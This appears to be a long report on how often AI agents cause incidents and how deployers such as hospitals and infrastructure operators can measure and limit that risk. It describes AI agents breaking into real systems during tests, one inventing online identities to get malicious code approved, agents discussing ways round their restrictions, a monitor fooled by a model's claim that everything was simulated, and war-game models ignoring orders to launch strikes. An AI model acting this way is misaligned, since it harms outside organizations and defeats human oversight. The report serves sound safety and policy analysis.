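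Anthropic has come closest to supplying such a count. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. That review missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and internal logs. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, comprising seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

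Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute. In one run, the model invented online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.

| Runs with an incident | Total examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|
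| 7 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| 6 | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9 | 43 runs of one exercise | 1 in 5 |

All three rates are arithmetically correct, but they differ by a factor of more than ten million. The first includes a great many tasks in which the model had no internet connection and no need for one. The last covers one model on one task, with the internet deliberately switched on and the safeguards off. That rate is also rough, since nine out of 43 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 35%. The institute also counted a broader range of actions than Anthropic did.

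A company deploying an agent would want to know how often, under its own conditions, the agent will get stuck on a job, have access to something it shouldn't touch, and use that access. Nobody has published that rate. Anthropic says it does not know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. It considers the behavior unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but in its sandbox test, which used ordinary software work, several models tried to escape in about half of runs or more.

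The number of incidents is also uncertain. The larger search found all four known cases, but this is modest evidence that it would have found an unknown one, since a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic's test of one of its regular monitors, itself a Claude model, gives another reason for doubt. On the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The larger search did find that run again, but its designers already knew about it.

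Victims can't report intrusions they haven't noticed, and the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July had not detected theirs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI agents working on a web research task left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, where they shared answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. Independent researchers discovered the posts, and OpenAI later confirmed the incident.

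Many less dramatic cases have probably gone unpublished. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst. Painter (2026) said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable information about what researchers have observed. To calculate an incident rate, companies would also have to record the runs without incidents, along with the access each agent had and whether its task was possible.

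## Past accidents and war games in defence and infrastructure

The public record contains few AI incidents in weapons, missile warning or power plants, where a mistake could do the most damage. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from accidents with older automated systems and from war games in which language models play national leaders.

### Friendly fire, a false warning and a faulty update

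On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for this were very broad because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a limited view of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they thought was self-defense.

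Ten days later, a Patriot battery killed an American Navy pilot after the system tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the accident in his book *Army of None* (2018). Since the first accident, crews had kept their launchers on standby so that they could not fire without a further step. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

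A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,600 for each missile. With some 60 batteries in operation, the task force estimated millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If there were two million, the two fatal errors, which killed three people, would be a rate of one in a million. That is ten times better than the strictest standard the Princeton researchers suggested for AI agents in critical infrastructure.

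The task force also criticized how the Army operated Patriot. The system was largely automatic, and the Army trained crews to trust its software. That makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when people are too slow to respond, but not when the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

In the Soviet case, the officer on duty had more time and trusted the machine less. On September 26, 1983, a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, reported it to his superiors as a false alarm. He later told journalists that the computer had rated the alert's reliability as "highest". But the system was new, ground radar showed nothing, and he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.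 He thought he had about an even chance of being right, and he had to wait more than 20 minutes to find out.

Petrov only advised the people who could launch missiles, and some historians doubt that Soviet leaders would have attacked on that alert alone. Much of the story also rests on his memory. But if it is accurate, he was right because he considered whether the reported attack made sense, which the system did not take into account. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and an officer who had seen it work perfectly for 20 years might have believed it.

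A small mistake at the software company CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure on July 19, 2024, when the company sent Windows customers a routine update to the rules its security program uses to spot attacks. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the new rule looked for 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing one from the wrong area of memory and crashed. Because it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the crash took down the whole machine. An automatic check had approved the update because it was also designed for 21 pieces of data.

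Four earlier rules of the same type had worked, because none of them had used the 21st piece of data. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next release a 5/6 chance of working (about 83%) after four successes in a row, which is a weak basis for sending it to every customer at once.

Customers could not review the update before it ran, because it installed itself even for those who had chosen to delay new versions of the program. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many affected machines crashed every time they restarted and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Repairing them at 15 minutes each would take about two million hours.

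The damage in these cases depended more on what the system could do by itself than on how serious the original error was. A false report of nuclear attack did no harm because the satellites could only inform an officer. One missing piece of data grounded flights and disrupted hospitals because the update went straight to the kernel.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. All three systems followed fixed rules, so investigators could identify the fault and engineers could correct it. A language model's errors are harder to trace, and Anthropic had to revise its explanation of its own incidents within two months. But a good model could use context that Patriot's rules ignored, such as flight schedules, and might have recognized a returning Tornado.

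### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early set of war games played by models that are now obsolete. In each game, eight copies of one model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each of five models played three scenarios ten times, for 150 games in total. All five escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict, and none showed a clear trend toward de-escalation. In some games, the hostility score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted these jumps.

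Nuclear attacks were a small share of all actions. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5 chose them 0.21% of the time, but the eight countries together took almost 600 actions per game, so there were an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, chose them about 7% of the time.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes later games in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), the tests comprised 14,400 simulations, and stronger reasoning often made such behavior more likely. Even rare disobedience of this kind matters, because human command offers no protection if the model ignores it.

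*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined how three language models chose targets in 90 war games. All three struck some civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per game and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the games went on, with the average on Drinkall's scale rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A short test would therefore have made the models look safer than they were.

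In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, featured in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

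GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Payne scored escalation up to 1,000, which meant full nuclear war.

| GPT-5.2's record | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Median of its highest escalation scores | 175 | 900 |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The first row counts both sides of a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which could explain some of the change. But someone who tested the model only without deadlines would have concluded that it was very cautious.

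To imitate accidents, Payne's game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. This twice took GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war when it had chosen a lesser step. In one of these games, it had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". As with the Patriot launchers, the step was supposed to stop short of the worst outcome, but one further error was then enough to cause it.

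Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy and collected 380,560 answers. On questions about escalating a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first figure is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, with both players making a choice in each turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, in which a model can lose and faces an opponent who escalates.

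Jensen and colleagues also measured consistency by asking each question five times, changing only the order of the options. The table covers the questions about escalation.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
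| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

For about a quarter of the questions, whether a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike depended on when someone asked. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

### From the game to the command post

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the alarm about such games is premature. They repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B, and tried simple changes that any user could make. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

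The result shows that the model's behaviour depends heavily on its setup, which is reassuring only if users set it up carefully. But each setup was played only ten times, so even one that produced no nuclear attacks could still produce them in about a quarter of games. The experiment also didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. A commander who needs a credible threat might remove the instruction that made the model calm.

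In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object more broadly that war games exist to study how people make decisions, while games between language models only show how language models behave. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach a model's training data.

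This is a good reason not to use the games to predict human wars. It is a weaker reason to ignore them when deciding whether a model should advise a commander, since the model would have the same training in that job. It is harder to know whether the model would act the same way, because a military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each complete system separately. A model might also play more aggressively because it recognizes that it is in a game. That would be only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation and acted recklessly on it.

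The games are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, but better evidence that its advice can change with a deadline, a few added words or another run of the same question.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon entered a legal fight over whether AI is reliable enough for war. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained on February 26 why Anthropic, which he leads, would not drop two limits on military use of its models. The limits covered mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had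 offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and the company refused the day before. On March 3, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

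Two courts then reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

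The Pentagon's case was partly about reliability too. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic worried about a model attacking the wrong target, while Hegseth worried about one stopping when soldiers depend on it, and either failure can kill people. But a contract that permits autonomous weapons doesn't make a model better at recognizing a target. The appeals court ruled on whether the Pentagon could reasonably treat Claude as a supply chain risk, not on whether any model is reliable enough to fire a weapon.

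Supporters of military AI mainly cite its speed. According to Drinkall, they hope it will let commanders take in more information, decide faster and carry less mental burden. Patriot partly supports this argument, since a crew working by hand would struggle to stop an incoming ballistic missile. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't act out of fear or revenge. Elbaum and Panter add that governments will use language models for planning regardless of what researchers advise, so it is more useful to show governments how to do it safely.

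Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have used the idea of an arms race with China to justify looser safety limits than engineers apply to other dangerous systems. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths per million people per year, with a target of 0.1. They think elected representatives and regulators should set such limits for AI after public debate.

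Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the argument that AI is safe enough once it makes no more mistakes than the average person, because AI's mistakes are different and harder to foresee. That is a fair objection to using an average as the only test, but an army choosing between a human crew and a machine still has to compare them. If the crew would kill more civilians than the machine, a rule that ignores the comparison could lead to more deaths.

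Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract, and the Pentagon insisted that the choice was its own. The critics Khlaaf and Myers West disagree with both sides of the lawsuit and want a public process to decide.

A limit on fully autonomous weapons also doesn't cover systems that only recommend targets. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *AI in War* (2026) says that the Pentagon used Claude in its targeting during the war with Iran, which began two days after Amodei's statement. The United States and Israel struck more than 900 targets in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds. Planners had probably chosen many of these in advance, and many officers can work at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. But if a system suggests targets at that pace, the person approving them may have no more time than the Patriot crew did.

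### Power, water and industrial control

Mistaken shutdowns are especially harmful in power and water systems because people depend on them continuously and a plant can take hours or days to restart. When pressure drops in a water network, for example, contaminated groundwater can leak into the pipes. An AI agent that shuts down a pumping station because it wrongly detects an intruder could therefore cause the same harm as a real attack.

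A false alarm and a missed warning both contributed to the North American blackout of August 14, 2003. According to the joint American and Canadian inquiry, high current and low voltage on an overloaded power line in Ohio triggered a relay meant to detect short circuits, and the relay disconnected the line although there was no short circuit. The line's load moved to other lines, more relays disconnected those, and within minutes about 50 million people lost power. Earlier that afternoon, the local utility's alarm software had failed without anyone noticing, so its operators did not know the grid was in trouble.

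A deliberate shutdown can also do harm. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline within about an hour of finding the ransom note because it feared the attack might spread to the controls. The shutdown lasted about five days and led to panic buying and empty filling stations. It may have been the right decision given what the company knew, but it caused most of the harm to the public.

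Suppose a control-room agent investigates 1,000 suspicious events a year, one of which is a real attack. If it shuts down the plant in 1% of the harmless cases, it causes about ten needless shutdowns for the one attack it stops. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if the attack would have done at least ten times as much harm as a shutdown. That may be true of an attack that could destroy a turbine, but probably not of one that would only have stopped the plant for a day.

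For some equipment, shutting down is the safe choice. Engineers design nuclear reactors to shut down when a sensor signals a problem, because an unnecessary shutdown is much better than a damaged core. In 2008, at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, a software update on one office computer reset data that the control system used. The safety system interpreted the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut down a reactor for two days. Nobody was in danger, but the grid lost the reactor's power. The consequences would be much more serious if the same error shut down a hundred plants on the same day.

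AI already controls some industrial equipment, mostly through systems built for one task. In 2018, Google announced that an AI was directly running the cooling in several of its data centers, with average energy savings of about 30%. It could act only within limits the operators had set, and they could take back control at any time. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Both are good evidence that AI can do such work within narrow limits. The chemical plant trial is much weaker evidence about rare failures, since 35 days without a failure is compatible with a risk of up to about 8% a day.

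Language models have more often had advisory roles. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, the utility PG&E introduced one that searches technical documents and has no control over the reactor. *NuHF Claw* (2026), a proposal for an AI agent that would help nuclear operators follow procedures, explains that letting such an agent act without restrictions in the control room would be dangerous because its answers vary from run to run and developers usually build agents to complete tasks rather than to contain risk. Nuclear plants rely on several independent layers of protection so that no single error can cause an accident, but an agent with authority over all of them would become a single point of failure.

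The proposal would therefore tie the agent's reasoning to engineering models that always give the same result for the same input, and leave the final decision to the operator. Official guidance on AI in industrial plants also favors keeping people in charge of safety decisions. But an operator with several minutes to check a recommendation is much more likely to catch an error than one who must respond in seconds. For the fastest decisions, such as disconnecting a line before it overheats, plants already use simple relays, but even those can misread what they measure, as the Ohio relay did.

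## How deployers assess and limit the risk

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to cut computers off from the network whenever it suspects an attack. Waiting for a person is risky because ransomware can spread between machines in minutes, but so is cutting off a computer that a nurse is using. The steps below are the usual ones in safety engineering, and official advice on AI agents recommends most of them.

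### What could go wrong, and how often is tolerable

The security team starts by listing harmful outcomes. The agent could isolate a healthy computer, choose the wrong one during a real attack, isolate hundreds at once, leave an infected one connected, or reconnect it too soon. It could also isolate a system that staff need in order to undo the agent's mistakes, such as the server that checks their passwords.

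The team then rates each outcome. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote, advises organizations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is easy to overestimate. An administrator can reconnect a laboratory server in two minutes, but a patient whose blood results came half an hour late may already have received the wrong treatment.

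Next, the hospital decides how often it can tolerate each error. Doctors should have a say because they know what happens on a ward when a system goes down. Suppose the agent examines 2,000 suspicious events a year, of which 20 are real attacks. The table covers the 1,980 harmless events.

| Computers | Harmless events a year | Tolerable needless isolations | Error rate this allows | Time to collect enough error-free cases |
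|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1,500 | 1 a week | 1 in 29 | 3 weeks |
| Ward | 440 | 1 a quarter | 1 in 110 | 9 months |
| Critical servers | 40 | 1 every 20 years | 1 in 800 | 60 years |

The last column uses the 3/*n* rule. Supporting a claim that the error rate is at most 1 in 110 requires about 330 error-free cases, the number of harmless events that occur on the wards in nine months.

The hospital also needs to set a limit on missed attacks. If it can accept one miss in 20, it needs to see the agent catch 60 attacks in a row, which would take three years. Testers can save time by staging attacks, but these may be easier to recognize than real ones.

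On these figures, the agent could soon isolate office computers by itself, and perhaps ward computers after a year. For servers, it should only make recommendations. It should have no technical means of disconnecting ventilators or infusion pumps.

### Testing the agent and widening its authority

Before connecting the agent to the live network, the team replays past events to it several times each. It then repeats the test with disturbances, such as a log that arrives ten minutes late, a server missing from the inventory, or differently worded instructions. Replaying 200 events five times gives 1,000 runs, but they are not independent. If the agent always answers the same way on the same event, they provide only as much evidence as 200 runs.

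The test should also include a task that the agent cannot complete, because several of the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI began with a blocked task. For example, testers could make the isolation command fail and see whether the agent reports the failure or finds another way, such as shutting down the network for a whole floor.

The agent then works on live events but only gives advice. Analysts should record their own decision before they see the agent's, because they may otherwise defer to it. If the results are good, the hospital lets the agent isolate office computers, and later ward computers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this "graduated autonomy" and recommend reducing an agent's authority if it fails.

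The rule for reducing an agent's authority has to allow for chance. If errors are independent, an agent that averages one error a quarter on the wards, the tolerable limit, will make two or more in 26% of quarters and three or more in 8%. Withdrawing authority after two errors in a quarter would therefore often restrict an acceptable agent. Waiting for three would do so less often but would take longer to catch a bad agent, because one with three times the tolerable error rate would make three or more errors in only 58% of quarters.

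Deployers can limit the worst-case damage by capping how many actions the agent can take without approval. The hospital could let the agent isolate at most five computers an hour on its own. In a real outbreak, the agent might need to isolate 200, so reaching the limit should immediately alert someone who can lift it.

Model updates are the hardest part of the plan. Princeton University's researchers recommend retesting agents at regular intervals, because an update can change an agent's reliability in ways that its accuracy does not show. But gathering enough live evidence for the ward computers takes nine months. If the vendor changes the model every three months, there will never be enough evidence to let the agent do more than give advice on the wards.

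Replaying saved events is much quicker, and the team could run 330 in an afternoon. But the saved events gradually become less useful as attackers change their methods and the hospital changes its equipment. A hospital should therefore seek a contract that lets it keep an old version of the model while it tests the new one.

### Methods from safety engineering

Engineers in other fields have long had to decide how reliable a protective system must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers have to meet a higher level when a failure could do more harm.

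| Level | Chance of failure when needed, for systems needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
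| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

The hospital's limit of one needless server isolation in 20 years is about 5.7 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour, which falls within SIL 1, the least demanding level. The hospital would need 60 years of its own events to demonstrate that it meets even this limit.

There are two problems with applying the levels to this agent. In most plants, shutting down is the safe state, so a needless shutdown doesn't count as a dangerous failure and the ranges don't limit it. A hospital would have to count it as dangerous. Also, engineers calculate these probabilities for random hardware faults, such as a worn-out relay. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead prescribes methods for designing and testing it, which get stricter at each level. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence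 to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels, and the strictest applies where a failure could cause a crash. The standard does not assign a failure rate to the software. At the strictest level, developers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfills it, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. A language model consists of billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement, so developers cannot trace requirements to parts of the model.

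Developers can adopt the practice of separating critical software from the rest. For example, a hospital could put a small conventional program between its AI agent and the network. The program would refuse to isolate certain machines and would limit the agent to isolating five an hour. Engineers could test every path through the program, and its limits would hold however badly the agent behaved.

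Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear plants, takes an accident apart into a chain of events and estimates the chance of each. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends isolating a critical server in 1% of harmless cases, or 0.4 times a year. If a person has to approve, they might agree 54% of the time, as analysts did with wrong "malicious" verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial. If a standby server then takes over nine times out of ten, the hospital loses the service about once in 46 years:

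0.4 × 0.54 × 0.1 ≈ 0.022 losses a year

That is well within the limit of once in 20 years, but the calculation assumes that the standby fails independently. The standby runs the same software and produces the same odd log entries, so the agent may recommend isolating it too. If it does so half the time, and the approver accepts both recommendations together, the hospital loses the service about once in eight years. The 1% and the nine out of ten are guesses, but the method still helps the hospital see which guess to check first.

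### Do reliability targets suit open-ended agents?

In a March 2026 letter, the Princeton researchers suggested a reliability of 99.9% to 99.999% for agents acting alone in critical infrastructure. That range happens to match SIL 3 and SIL 4 for safety systems that a plant rarely has to use. The researchers also recommended IEC 61508 as a model and asked NIST for guidance on reliability requirements for different kinds of work.

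They also thought it implausible that agents would reach this range within a few years without research aimed specifically at reliability, because the last few failures are the hardest to remove. They noted that extending current progress in a straight line might suggest otherwise.

A numerical target suits a narrow decision, such as whether to isolate one computer, because the hospital can count the decisions and someone can usually tell later which were right. The target is much harder to apply to a job such as "respond to this intrusion". One response may take three actions and another 300, experts may disagree about whether a response went well, and next year's intrusions will be different.

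The worst failures may also be actions that nobody considered part of the job. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data was trying to fix a password problem. Even if it had fixed 99.9% of such problems, its owner would have learned nothing from that about the risk of it deleting data.

Reliability targets make more sense for particular actions than for an agent as a whole. A hospital, for example, can require fewer than one needless server isolation per 800 harmless events. It doesn't need a target for deleting backups if it gives the agent no permission to delete them.

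### Official guidance and binding rules

Governments have mostly published advice on this subject. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. They expect such models to be used mostly in business systems, on data sent out from the plant, with no permanent connection back to its controls.

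They also tell operators to compare the number of false alarms from an AI system with the number of real events, and to set thresholds for switching back to conventional automation. But their sample assessment, for an AI that predicts generator failures, gives no figure for false alarms. It sets precise goals for the benefits, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but for errors it requires only that false alarms be "rare".

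In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended that designers, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval, and that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. It also advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out isolating ward computers, and probably much of the security work companies already give to agents.

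For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by several AI agents. This safeguard looks weak because agents that run on the same model, or even on similar ones, may all make the same mistake. For high-stakes actions, the agencies also recommend approval by a person.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organizations to keep adopting AI for cyber defense, provided they began with lower-risk uses.

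NIST's January 2026 request for information, to which the Princeton researchers replied, imposed no duties. In February, while the request was still open, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support voluntary, industry-led standards. Two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, co-wrote the May guidance, but it is also only advice. CISA's principles end with a statement that any action taken under them is voluntary.

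Binding rules mostly don't cover how reliable a deployed AI agent must be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. Both laws require developers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic or "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, but neither limits the error rate of an agent used by, for example, a hospital.

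The EU act also has rules for high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in power and water supply. But its preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so those rules probably don't cover an agent that only defends a water company's network, even if the agent can stop the pumps by mistake.

The HIPAA Security Rule requires American hospitals to assess risks to electronic patient records and to plan for working through an outage. An AI agent would belong in that assessment, but the hospital would have to decide for itself what error rates are tolerable.

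### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

AI developers face a harder version of the hospital's problem, because they work with new models before anyone knows how they behave. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

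The company also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert, they are supposed to pause the work.

A second pause followed soon. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that on September 20 an agent in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured name server and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

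In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a three-stage system in which a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, on real work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | The model's own training, filters and later investigation |

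This is the hospital's approach on a larger scale, with more access at each stage. The second stage is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI monitors all use of its leading models at this stage.

The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is useful, but it would have made little difference in September, when nearly all of the delay came before anyone gave the order. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. Model output also stops if the control system fails. That is the right default for research, but a hospital whose agent shut down during an attack would need another defense ready to take over.

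OpenAI has also begun to use the idea of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the hospital's safety case, the claim might be that the agent will cause the loss of laboratory records at most once in 20 years. The evidence would include the test results, the limit on isolations and the standby server. A critic would first question the assumption that the standby fails independently.

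OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that rigorous ones are harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. A developer training its most capable model so far has no equivalent of the decades of flights by similar aircraft that an aircraft engineer can draw on.

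OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a small group of employees a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so the company withdrew access and used the failures to design new tests. The staged approach worked as intended, because the failures appeared within this small group, but passing the original tests had not shown that the model was ready.

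### Anthropic's changes and its "low" rating

Anthropic changed its procedures after the incidents it disclosed in July. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. When a model tries to escape, a new filter blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks its outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access").

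The company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that year, and in April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, such as rewarding a model for cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about such tasks as false alarms, much as tired analysts do in a security operations center.

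Anthropic says its risk assessment overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Its pre-release tests did not predict the incidents, although it had already described both of the faults it now blames, biased reasoning and recklessness, in documents published with earlier models. It had not worked out what would happen if a model with those tendencies had no safeguards, an impossible task and an open internet connection. A risk assessment has to consider such combinations, and a probabilistic assessment is meant to do so by tracing chains of events.

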